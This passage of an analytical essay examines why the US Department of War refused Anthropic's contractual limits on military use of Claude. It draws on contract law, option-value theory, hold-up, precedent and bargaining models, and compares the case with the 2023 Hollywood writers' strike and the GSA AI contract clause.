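A party's aims can also change while the same people are in charge. The department turned against Anthropic's restrictions within months of the July 2025 agreement, under the same secretary.

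A clause binds later officials because the contracting party is the United States, not the official who signs it. They can still try to escape it, and a government has more ways to do so than most contracting parties.

### How far a contract binds a government

Most US government contracts allow *termination for convenience*, which lets the government end the contract even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The government pays for completed work and some of the costs of stopping, but generally not the profit the supplier expected from the rest. If a department later wants to use the product in a way the contract forbids, it can therefore cancel and buy from someone else. That may be good enough for a supplier that mainly wants to keep its own product from being used for X.

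A department that breaks the clause but keeps the contract is harder to deal with. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that under the ordinary rules, a supplier must typically keep performing during a dispute and seek relief afterwards, usually money. A decision may come months or years after the use that caused the dispute. Money is also a poor remedy for this kind of breach. If the department used Claude to spy on Americans, those Americans would suffer most of the harm, and Anthropic would have to put a dollar value on its own, smaller loss.

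These rules did not apply by default to Anthropic's 2025 agreement. It was an *other transaction*, a flexible kind of agreement that agencies use for research and prototypes and that falls outside the main federal procurement regulation. The Contract Disputes Act, which gives ordinary contractors a procedure for their claims, does not apply to it. The parties can write similar procedures into the agreement, but if they do not, the supplier may have few ways to pursue a claim. This freedom can also help a supplier, which can use it to add restrictions if the agency agrees, as Tillipman notes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

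The rights can also be spread over several contracts. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's software, so some of the relevant terms may be in an agreement between Palantir and Anthropic rather than one with the department.

The government also makes the law, and can use that power to defeat its own contracts. Under the *sovereign acts doctrine*, it is not liable as a contractor for the effects of public and general measures it takes as a government. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man was waiting for silk he had bought from the Army when the federal railroad authorities stopped carrying silk by freight. The price fell before the silk arrived. He could not recover his loss, because the embargo applied to everyone.

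The Supreme Court showed the limits of this doctrine in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators had persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting item called supervisory goodwill toward their required capital. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three institutions that later brought the case. The Court held the government liable for breach of contract. In the lead opinion, Justice David Souter reasoned that the government had accepted the risk that the law would change, though it had not promised to leave the law alone, and so had to pay when the law changed.

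Under *Winstar*, a supplier might win compensation if the department broke a clause against a kind of surveillance, but the ruling would not stop the surveillance. A new law that merely permitted the surveillance would probably not excuse the department from the clause, though a law that required it might.

All these remedies also depend on the supplier finding out. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and might never learn of a classified programme. Even if it did, it might not be able to withdraw Claude. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

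### Why demand a weak clause, and why refuse it

If the clause is this hard to enforce, it is unclear why Anthropic risked so much for it. The department's refusal is just as puzzling, because a department that expected to ignore the clause could have signed it and kept the product.

A clause can be worth arguing about even if it usually fails. Suppose the clause in the earlier example stops X in only a third of the cases where the buyer wants to do it. The chance of X falls from 30% to 20%, and the supplier's expected loss falls from $12 million to $8 million. This is now less than the $10 million the supplier earns from the sale, so it agrees to sell.

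The same weak clause also costs the buyer an expected $3 million. The buyer has a 10% chance of giving up a use worth $20 million, which is an expected loss of $2 million. If breaking the clause causes $5 million of legal and political trouble, the 20% chance of breaking it adds $1 million. If a rival offers a product that is worth only $1 million less and has no such clause, the buyer should choose the rival.

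This arithmetic assumes that a clause that courts rarely enforce would still prevent some uses. It would do so most plausibly because government lawyers read contracts, and an officer who wants to use a product in a new way may have to get past a lawyer who can see that the text forbids it. Secretary Hegseth's order suggests that he expected written terms to matter. It set a 180-day deadline for the "any lawful use" term and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints", as Tillipman quotes. There would be less need to remove such terms if everyone ignored them. This evidence is indirect, because Hegseth may have been more concerned about suppliers arguing with the department or about setting a pattern for later deals. An example of a lawyer blocking a use because of Anthropic's policy would be much stronger evidence.

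A clause also makes it possible to prove a breach. OpenAI's agreement with the department refers to existing legal limits on surveillance. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology that OpenAI generally could not sue over violations of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that the department had broken its contract. An inspector or employee who saw a forbidden use could also cite a specific term. If the department had only stated an intention, it could reply that it had changed its mind. This advantage is smaller for classified work, where few people see the use and fewer can talk about it.

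Staff and the public can also hold a party to a text. OpenAI announced its deal on February 27, 2026 and published some of the language. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and many users boycotted OpenAI. By March 2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced new wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman attributes the change to this backlash rather than to any legal review. It came within three days, while a contract claim might not have achieved it in years. But the pressure was mainly on OpenAI, which needs staff and customers. The public could discuss the wording only because OpenAI had released it.

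The lawyers therefore probably matter most for secret uses, since they can object even when nobody outside the government knows what is happening.

Anthropic also had few other protections. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) points out that the company's published "constitution" for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, did not govern its military models, and concludes that the limits on military use were contractual. Abiri and Tillipman both think public institutions should settle such questions rather than leave them to contracts. Anthropic could reasonably agree and still want the clause until Congress acted.

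### Why a party that means to comply may avoid binding form

States often choose a non-binding accord over a treaty, or sign a treaty with no procedure for settling disputes. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003, a draft of a 2005 article) explains why they might do this even if they hope to comply. When a company breaks a contract and pays damages, the other side receives the money, so the payment does not make the two sides poorer overall. When a state breaks a treaty, its main penalty is usually a loss of reputation, and the other state does not gain what the violator loses. Making an agreement binding therefore makes violations rarer but increases the two states' combined loss when one occurs.

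Guzman gives an example in which two states each gain 5 if they comply with an agreement and nothing if they do not. Without a tribunal to settle disputes, the chance of compliance is 50%, so each state expects to gain 2.5. A tribunal raises the chance to 60%, but each state now loses 2 in reputation if there is a violation. Each then expects 60% of 5 minus 40% of 2, which is 2.2, so both are better off without the tribunal. If the tribunal raises compliance to 70%, each expects 2.9 and they should include it. The break-even point is about 64%.

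More generally, let $p$ be the chance of compliance without binding form and $p'$ the chance with it. If compliance is worth $V$ to each side and a violation of the binding version costs each side $c$, then binding form is worthwhile when

$$(p' - p)V > (1 - p')c$$

Guzman is less convinced by the common explanation that states avoid binding treaties because they want flexibility, since a treaty can include an escape clause or a right to leave at short notice. The same objection applies to flexibility as an explanation for the Department of War's position, because the Department could have asked for a restriction it could withdraw from instead of no restriction.

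Guzman's theory only partly fits the department's dispute with Anthropic. He assumes that both states choose the form that is best for them jointly, whereas the department and Anthropic wanted different things. But a broken use restriction could cause the kind of loss he describes, because a scandal, or a quarrel with a supplier during a military operation, might hurt the department far more than any damages would help Anthropic. A department that was 90% sure it would comply could reasonably treat the other 10% as a reason not to sign. If it were certain it would comply, $p'$ would equal 1, the right-hand side would be zero, and this reason for refusing would disappear.

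## Option value: the cost of giving up an unlikely use

The first cost in the condition for signing is $qL$, the probability $q$ that a party will later want to do X multiplied by its loss $L$ if it cannot. Economists call this *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open when the future is uncertain.

### Forests and factories

Much of the theory of option value began with decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who waits a year can still build the road, but cannot bring back a forest once it is felled. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average will make irreversible choices too often, even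 if they do not mind risk.

The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to build a factory. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an expected profit of $386 in today's money. The company should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the argument in a 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. In a passage quoted in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, they call the lost option "an opportunity cost that must be included as part of the cost" of investing.

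Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity fit the theory better than the ordinary rule of investing whenever the expected profit is positive. The OECD chapter also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To commit now instead of a year later, when they would know more, they implicitly wanted compensation of over 75% of what they would pay on average for the clean-up. But the theory does not guarantee that the option is worth much in a particular case. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

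### What the promise costs

A promise resembles a felled forest in that the buyer cannot undo it alone. Its loss $L$ is the difference between what X would be worth to it when the need arose, $U$, and the value of its best alternative, $A$, so

$$\text{cost of the promise} = q \times (U - A)$$

Suppose a buyer is negotiating a five-year contract that includes a promise not to do X. Each year there is a 1% chance that events will make it want to do X, which comes to 4.9% over the five years ($1 - 0.99^5$). X would then be worth 1 billion dollars to the buyer, and the best alternative, perhaps an older system or a rival's product, would be worth 200 million. The promise therefore has an expected cost of 4.9% of the 800 million difference, or about 39 million. If the buyer would gain only 20 million by signing, it refuses, even though it is telling the truth when it says it does not plan to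 do X.

If the supplier can release the buyer from the promise, and the buyer expects a timely release in nine cases out of ten, the expected cost falls to about 3.9 and the buyer signs. With these numbers, it would sign even if it expected a timely release in only about half the cases.

The answer also depends on the other numbers. If the yearly chance were below about 0.5%, the buyer would sign even without a release. It would also sign if a rival's product were worth 950 in the emergency, because the promise would then cost only about 2.5. The formula assumes the buyer keeps its word. If it could break the promise at a cost of 300 in damages and embarrassment, it would do so in the emergency, and the expected cost of signing would fall to about 15.

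Unlikely uses with very large stakes are the hardest to value. If a use has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming necessary and would then be worth 100,000, promising to give it up costs about 100. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the promise costs about 10 and the buyer signs. Nobody has the data to tell these two chances apart, so two honest negotiators can reach opposite conclusions. A dishonest negotiator can justify almost any refusal by imagining a larger disaster.

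### Postponing the promise

The cost of 39 comes from losing the option to use X. A buyer that refuses also keeps the option to sign later, once it knows more.

Suppose signing is worth 10 a year, or 50 over the five years, and the 4.9% now reflects doubt about a new technology. A one-year trial will settle whether the buyer will ever want X. If the buyer signs today, it expects to gain 50 minus 39, or about 11. If it waits, there is a 95.1% chance that the trial will rule X out, and the buyer can then sign for the remaining four years and gain 40. Waiting is therefore worth about 38. The buyer should refuse today, even though it would accept the same offer if it could not sign later.

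Almost all of that 38 comes from the trial. If the buyer expected to learn nothing, signing a year late would be worth less than 1. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the value of learning while one waits from the value of being able to act later without learning anything. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, had argued that the environmental and investment versions of option value were equivalent, but Traeger explains that they measure different things.

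The option to postpone a decision explains little of the Department of War's refusal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on February 27, 2026 that the department's position on access to Anthropic's models "has never wavered and will never waver". A party waiting for more information would have said what it hoped to learn. Anthropic's position on autonomous warfare was closer to postponement, since part of Dario Amodei's objection was that Claude could not yet do it reliably.

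### When it is better to have fewer choices

Keeping every option open is not always wise. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who is saving money. She values flexibility because she will learn later how badly she needs to spend it, but she also values a limit because she expects to be tempted to spend too much. If she faced no temptation, she should keep all her choices. When she is tempted and nobody else can observe her needs, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. If an outsider could verify her needs, a contract could list the circumstances in which she may spend more.

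*Commitment vs. Flexibility* applies the same model to a government that knows more than its citizens about the value of public spending but also likes spending more than they do. The citizens should always limit how much it can spend, even when officials report the greatest need, because a biased official in that position would always spend more than the citizens wanted. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility*, corrected two of the paper's other results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", which lets the official choose some options only by wasting resources.

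A department that trusts its future officials will therefore see only drawbacks in a use restriction. A supplier that thinks those officials may be too eager to do X will see a benefit, even if both agree on how likely an emergency is. The model also supports a contractual exception for any emergency that outsiders can verify, and an incoming missile is among the easiest to verify.

### The incoming missiles

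In early December 2025, Emil Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would stop it from helping if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported two versions of the answer in Semafor, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had replied that the department should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said that every draft the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence "and similar uses".

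Other accounts differ in the details. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile, the meeting is in January, and a defence official paraphrases Amodei as saying the department could call and "we'd work it out". In his court statement, Michael dated the meeting to December 4 and said the department would have had to call "in real time" for an exception. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that an approval role had never come up in the negotiations, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were "very close"* (2026).

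SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes Michael as saying on a podcast that Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and another for a swarm of drones. He objected that exceptions do not work because he could not predict everything the department might use AI for over the next 20 years. In an interview with Pirate Wires, he recalled Anthropic saying that the missile might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". Both sides therefore seem to agree that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence, but they disagree about whether the department would have had to ask each time.

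A written exception for missile defence removes missile attacks from $q$, leaving only the uses that nobody thought to list. An exception by telephone works like the release in the numerical example, so it helps only if the answer comes in time, which in Michael's scenario meant within 90 seconds. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

A high rate of release can also be misleading, because the most valuable uses may be the most urgent. Suppose that nine emergencies in ten develop slowly and make X worth 500, while the tenth is sudden and makes it worth 5,500. The average is still 1,000. If the supplier grants a release in every slow emergency but never in a sudden one, it still grants nine in ten, but the promise costs the buyer about 26 instead of 3.9, and the buyer refuses again.

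However, the department would be unlikely to connect Claude to a missile-defence system for the first time during an attack. It would spend years building and testing the system, so it would have plenty of time to ask for a release from the clause. If an attack came before it got one, officers could use Claude and argue about the contract afterwards. A more realistic drawback is that the clause might stop the department from developing such a system.

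Twenty years is also much longer than the promise under discussion, since the July 2025 agreement ran for two. The department could have asked for different terms when the agreement expired, although by then it might have built so much around Claude that leaving would be hard.

### Hold-up

Economists call this danger *hold-up*. Once a buyer depends on a supplier, the supplier can demand more than it could before the deal, and its power is greatest in an emergency. In the numerical example, X is worth 800 more to the buyer than the alternative, so a supplier whose consent the buyer needs could ask for almost 800. If the buyer expects to pay 400 for a release, the promise costs it 19.6 and it is barely willing to sign. If it expects to pay 600, the promise costs about 29 and it refuses, even though it is certain to get the release. A supplier might also ask for a change of policy instead of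 money.

The department's leaders seem to have worried about dependence. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, writes that they realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access. Michael said on a podcast that he needed a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle". Hegseth said that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

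Anthropic's offers to help the department move to another supplier give it little reason to fear hold-up now. But a buyer also has to consider what a supplier could do later, under different managers or if the relationship worsens.

Removing the restrictions would not have ended the dependence either. A sole supplier with no say over how the buyer uses its product can still raise the price at renewal or withhold the next model. A second supplier would protect the department better, because it would weaken Anthropic's bargaining position and raise $A$, the value of the alternative. If the other vendors that Hegseth mentioned could replace Claude in an emergency, the lost option was worth little. The department could reply that those vendors were not ready, since in February 2026 Claude was still one of the only models available for classified work.

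The department also had hold-up power over Anthropic, because many of the company's other customers were defence contractors. Hegseth used Anthropic's dependence on them when he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk.

### Hollywood's annual meetings

Film and television studios refused to make a similar promise in 2023. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for screenwriters, proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from training AI on its members' scripts. The studios, which bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss the technology. The meetings would have required little of the studios and left every use open. The writers went on strike in May.

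By August, the studios were offering a promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*. WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) called the wider counteroffer "neither nothing, nor nearly enough".

The agreement that ended the strike in September went much further. AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not force writers to use it and had to tell them if any material the studios gave them came from AI. But the agreement did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts. The guild kept the ability to challenge the practice, as the law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted, and the studios reserved their own rights.

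Option value fits this pattern fairly well. The studios gave up uses they could describe in a sentence and for which human writers were a good alternative, but kept training, whose future value nobody could estimate. The strike had also given the studios more to gain by signing, so they could accept in September what they had refused in the spring even if their plans for AI had not changed. However, ordinary bargaining over money could have produced a similar result, because paying for training was likely to be expensive.

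The agreement the two sides negotiated in 2026 runs until May 1, 2030 and keeps the 2023 terms except where it amends them (WGA, 2026). TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reported that a studio planning to license scripts for training commercial AI systems must now meet with the guild, which can use the meeting to negotiate payment. But the studios did not agree to pay writers for such use or to stop training AI on their work, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

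People familiar with the talks told TheWrap that the studios did not want to set a rate in this round because no licensing deals were imminent. A real deal would show what the scripts were worth, and a rate set in advance might be far too high or too low. But postponing the promise also helps the studios because, if a deal comes up in 2028, the writers will have to negotiate over it without the pressure of an expiring contract.

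### Does a party that values the option mislead?

One objection to the theory is that a buyer that refuses to give up X must intend to do X in some circumstances, because an option is worth something only if its owner might use it. If so, the buyer misleads the supplier when it says it has no such intention.

This confuses being open to something with having decided on it. A couple who keep a spare room might take in a lodger if they ever need money, but they have not decided to. Likewise, the 4.9% can be a forecast of what the buyer will want, without any decision about what it will do. But a buyer that has decided to do X if a certain event occurs has a *conditional intention*, and saying "we do not intend to do X" can mislead. On Owens's account of stated intentions, a speaker must not mislead the listener about how likely he is to carry out his plan. The buyer might not need to mention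 a 1% chance, but it would need to mention a standing plan for a war it considers likely.

The objection has some merit for autonomous weapons. Parnell had said that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. But on a podcast that aired in early March, Michael described an autonomous counterattack against missiles and a laser that could shoot down drones autonomously, and said he needed a partner on autonomy because "someday it'll be real". The department evidently wanted some of these uses. Parnell may have meant that a person would always switch the system on, or he may have been thinking only of offensive weapons. But according to The Next Web, Michael had told Amodei by email that "there is no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons.

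Parnell could have said that the department wanted autonomy for certain kinds of defence and had no current plans for other kinds. That would have been more accurate, and the department would have lost little by saying it, since Anthropic said it was willing to allow missile defence.

Option value explains the refusal on surveillance less well, because the emergencies Michael described all involved weapons. But he complained on the podcast that Anthropic would not let the department "bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI. Either the department wanted a use close to the limit, or the two sides disagreed about what "mass surveillance" covered.

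### The cost to everyone else

An option that is valuable to the buyer can harm other people. Suppose that if the buyer in the example does X, the supplier loses 300 and the public loses 700. With a 4.9% chance of X, their expected losses are about 15 and 34. The total of 49 is more than the 39 that the option is worth to the buyer, so the parties and the public would be better off overall with the clause. But the public takes no part in the negotiation, and the supplier would pay at most 15 extra to get the clause. Added to the buyer's existing gain of 20, that makes 35, which is still too little to persuade the buyer to sign.

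Michael answered that elected institutions already represent the public. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* reports that he called it "not democratic" for a company to impose limits beyond those Congress had passed. This is a good reply where Congress has considered the use in question, but it is weaker where the law has not kept up with technology, which Amodei argued was the case for surveillance.

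Doing X can also be harder to reverse than promising not to. Arrow, Fisher and Henry wanted planners to be more cautious about destroying forests, because a standing forest can still be either kept or cut down. A supplier can release a buyer from a clause, but nobody can undo a mistaken strike. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where acting early may waste unrecoverable money and waiting may allow irreversible warming.

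## Precedent: how one concession affects later contracts

A buyer may refuse a promise it could accept in a single contract because, once it agrees, other suppliers will ask for the same promise. This *precedent effect* is the cost $P$ in the condition for signing.

### From one contract to eight

In the option-value example, a buyer that expected a timely release in nine emergencies out of ten lost an expected $3.9 million by promising not to do X. It signed, because the contract was worth $20 million to it. Now suppose it has seven other suppliers, each doing separate work, and each obtains the same promise with probability $r$. The total cost in millions of dollars is

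$$3.92 \times (1 + 7r)$$

where 3.92 is the 3.9 before rounding. If $r$ is 0.5, the total is about $17.6 million and the buyer still signs. If $r$ is 0.8, it is about $25.9 million and the buyer refuses. The answer changes at about 0.59, although the buyer's plans for X are the same throughout.

The expected cost of $25.9 million assumes that each supplier does separate work. If all eight could do the same job equally well, the buyer would lose X only if every one of them had the clause. With $r$ at 0.8 and each supplier acting independently, the chance that all seven copy the first is 21%, and the expected cost falls to about $0.8 million. If the seven always made the same choice, it would be about $3.1 million. Precedent therefore costs a buyer much more when its suppliers are hard to replace.

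### Principles in bargaining

Schelling discussed precedent in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A union that demands $2.07½ an hour will struggle to explain why it could not accept a cent less. If it instead demands that wages keep up with the cost of living, and that comes to $2.07½, it has a reason to stop there. Its refusal to take less is also more believable, because other employers would notice if it gave way, and that would weaken the principle.

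Schelling thought precedent favoured the side with more negotiations under way. A union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would hurt it with all the rest, but an employer with a single plant cannot make that argument.

"All lawful uses" is a principle of this kind. If the Department of War accepted two exceptions from Anthropic, it would have to explain to the next supplier why it could not accept a third. Anthropic had also made its own position easier to defend by agreeing to drop most of its restrictions and excluding only two named uses, each for a stated reason.

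### The chain-store game

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Reinhard Selten studied whether it is worthwhile to be tough now for the sake of later encounters. In his example, a chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens and the chain tolerates it, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war, both earn nothing.

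It seems sensible for the chain to fight early. If it fights two rivals, frightens off the next fifteen and tolerates the last three, it earns 81, compared with 40 for tolerating all twenty. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will tolerate the rival there. The 19th rival can see this and knows that a fight in its own town would not deter the 20th, so it opens too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but wrote that he would fight early if he had to play the game himself.

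Two 1982 papers, David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, resolved the paradox by assuming that rivals think there is a small chance the chain is the kind that always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight too, because the first time it tolerates a rival, everyone learns that it is ordinary.

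Rivals may stay out even if they see only a tiny chance that the chain is tough. In the last town, a rival stays out only if that chance is above one half. In the town before, an ordinary chain will sometimes fight so that the last rival takes it for a tough one. This doubles the chance of a price war, so a one-quarter chance that the chain is tough is enough to keep the rival out. Each extra town halves the threshold, so with $n$ towns left the chance needs to exceed only $1/2^n$. With 20 towns left, that is about one in a million. If the rivals start out believing there is a 1% chance that the chain is tough, the first 14 stay out, and the chain's reputation begins to fail only in the last six towns.

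The Department of War resembles the chain. Its suppliers are like the rivals, and asking for a use restriction is like opening a new shop. But a refusal hurts a supplier much less than a price war hurts a rival. A supplier that is refused and signs anyway has lost only a little time, so it might as well ask, however tough the buyer's reputation. To discourage requests, the buyer has to take its business elsewhere or punish the supplier for asking.

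The department's treatment of Anthropic would have affected its later contracts with other companies. In her August judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had announced the penalties on social media before the formal process began, and concluded that it wanted to make "a public example" of the company. Trade associations for government contractors told her that their members feared similar treatment. Lin also thought the record plausibly supported the idea that the government would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. A buyer that cared about its reputation might make such a deal if it could keep it quiet.

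However, suppliers that agreed with Lin that the penalties were a response to public criticism would learn to negotiate in private, and they might still ask for restrictions.

### Contracts that do the copying

Some contracts make copying automatic. A *most-favoured-customer clause* entitles a customer to any better terms that the seller later gives someone else. Suppose a seller charges eight customers $100 each and one of them asks for $10 off. If the other seven have this clause, the discount costs the seller $80 instead of $10, so the seller will probably refuse. Thomas Cooper (1986), in *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion*, showed that sellers can benefit from a clause that appears to favour their customers, because it gives them a good reason not to cut prices.

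A clause about uses could work the same way, entitling a supplier to any restriction the buyer accepts from another supplier. If all seven suppliers in the example had this clause and invoked it, $r$ would be 1 and the promise would cost $31.4 million. Ordinary precedent has a weaker effect, because a supplier without the clause must first hear about the concession and then have enough leverage to get it.

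### The January memo

In a January 9 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract by July 8. The order contained no exceptions and made the department's position uniform.

Before the memo, an exception for Anthropic would have been one term in one contract. Afterwards, Emil Michael would have had to depart from Hegseth's order to grant it. In Schelling's terms, Hegseth had put a principle at stake, which made the department's refusal more believable and a compromise harder. But the department had already asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions in autumn 2025, so the memo could at most have hardened an existing position.

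The idea that precedent was a motive is also only an inference from how broadly the rule applies. Hegseth's stated reason was that usage policies "may limit lawful military applications", and he did not mention suppliers copying one another. A uniform rule is also easier to follow, because if eight suppliers each set their own limits, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which job.

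Other parts of the memo should lower the cost of any one restriction. Hegseth ordered programmes to build AI systems from parts they can replace quickly, without help from the main contractor. If that works, the department's suppliers become more interchangeable, as in the $0.8 million case. Hegseth also said that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns. If no other vendor wanted the restriction, $r$ was low and a single exception would have done little harm.

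A different explanation for the vendors' silence, based on the chain-store game, is that suppliers do not ask for what they expect a buyer to refuse. Some of the vendors' employees did want limits. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed the letter supporting Anthropic, and they would presumably have pressed their employers to copy any exception Anthropic won.

### The civilian clause

The demand soon spread beyond the military. On March 6, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for civilian agencies, published a draft clause for AI purchases. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and would not allow the systems to refuse a request because of a supplier's own discretionary policies. But the draft also let an agency and a supplier agree to change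 the licence for a particular order, an exception that Hegseth's memo did not contain.

Companies objected strongly, and GSA retreated. Its June redraft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The agency received more than 75 further comments that summer (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It then issued the clause as a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Officials could use it at once and add it to existing contracts.

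GSA retreated on some points but kept the March draft's rule that the government's clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the final clause takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service. The agency seems to have been more willing to narrow what it was buying than to let suppliers' policies override its terms.

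The episode is mixed evidence for the precedent account. It shows that a term can spread quickly, since the civilian draft came out eight weeks after Hegseth's memo. But if a concession by one part of the government seriously harmed the others, GSA's June draft should have worried the department, because any supplier could now point to a federal agency that had proposed to do without the broad licence. The department could answer that contracts for civilian office software are a poor guide to military ones.

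### The agreements with other suppliers

On May 1, the department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. DW, the German broadcaster, listed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) adds Oracle. The department said it would deploy the technology for "lawful operational use".

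Three of the companies had already accepted broad terms: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's xAI (Curry, 2026, *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*). *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story in Hiru News, gives the wording for Google as "any lawful government purpose".

The department would want this outcome if it had refused Anthropic to discourage other suppliers from seeking restrictions, but the same thing would have happened if those suppliers had never wanted any. Amazon and Microsoft were mainly providing computing infrastructure, so they had less reason to care how the department used a model. Google, however, left the military's Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recall in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. A company with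 that history might well have asked for the same limits as Anthropic if Anthropic had kept them, but Google could also have changed its mind for other reasons in the eight years since.

Secrecy should weaken precedent, because suppliers cannot cite terms they have never seen. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter that the department has released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". But some terms still become public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover the department's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which contain an "information sharing" provision. The department evidently reused some of its terms, though a buyer can repeat a term it likes more easily than a supplier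 can copy one the buyer dislikes.

The department also seems able to tailor standard terms when it wants to. In October, it issued a memo with contract language to implement President Trump's rules against ideological bias in AI. Compliance is mandatory, but the memo lets each part of the department adapt the wording to "the specific context and risk level" of its purchase (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The department could in principle have allowed the same flexibility for use restrictions, though officials are in a stronger position when adapting their own rule than when accepting a supplier's.

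Holding firm was disruptive for the department. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. A buyer that cared only about this one contract would have had little reason to accept such disruption over uses it said it did not want. Concern about precedent could explain the decision, but so could simple anger or a strong wish to keep those uses available.

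### The supplier's own precedent problem

If Anthropic had dropped the two restrictions for the department, its other customers could have asked for the same. The GSA draft shows how soon that might have happened, and Anthropic already had an agreement with GSA to supply all three branches of government.

Foreign governments raise a harder problem, because "lawful" depends on whose law applies. If Anthropic promises to allow all lawful uses in the United States, American constitutional limits still apply. A government with weaker privacy law could ask for the same wording, which would then permit much more. Anthropic could refuse, but it would then have to explain why it trusted one government's laws and not another's.

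The same arithmetic applies to the supplier as to the buyer. In the option-value example, the supplier's expected loss from X was about $15 million. If three other governments each have an even chance of obtaining the same permission, with the same risk, the expected loss rises to about $37 million. Precedent can therefore make both sides less willing to concede, even in a disagreement they could have settled easily if it affected only one contract.

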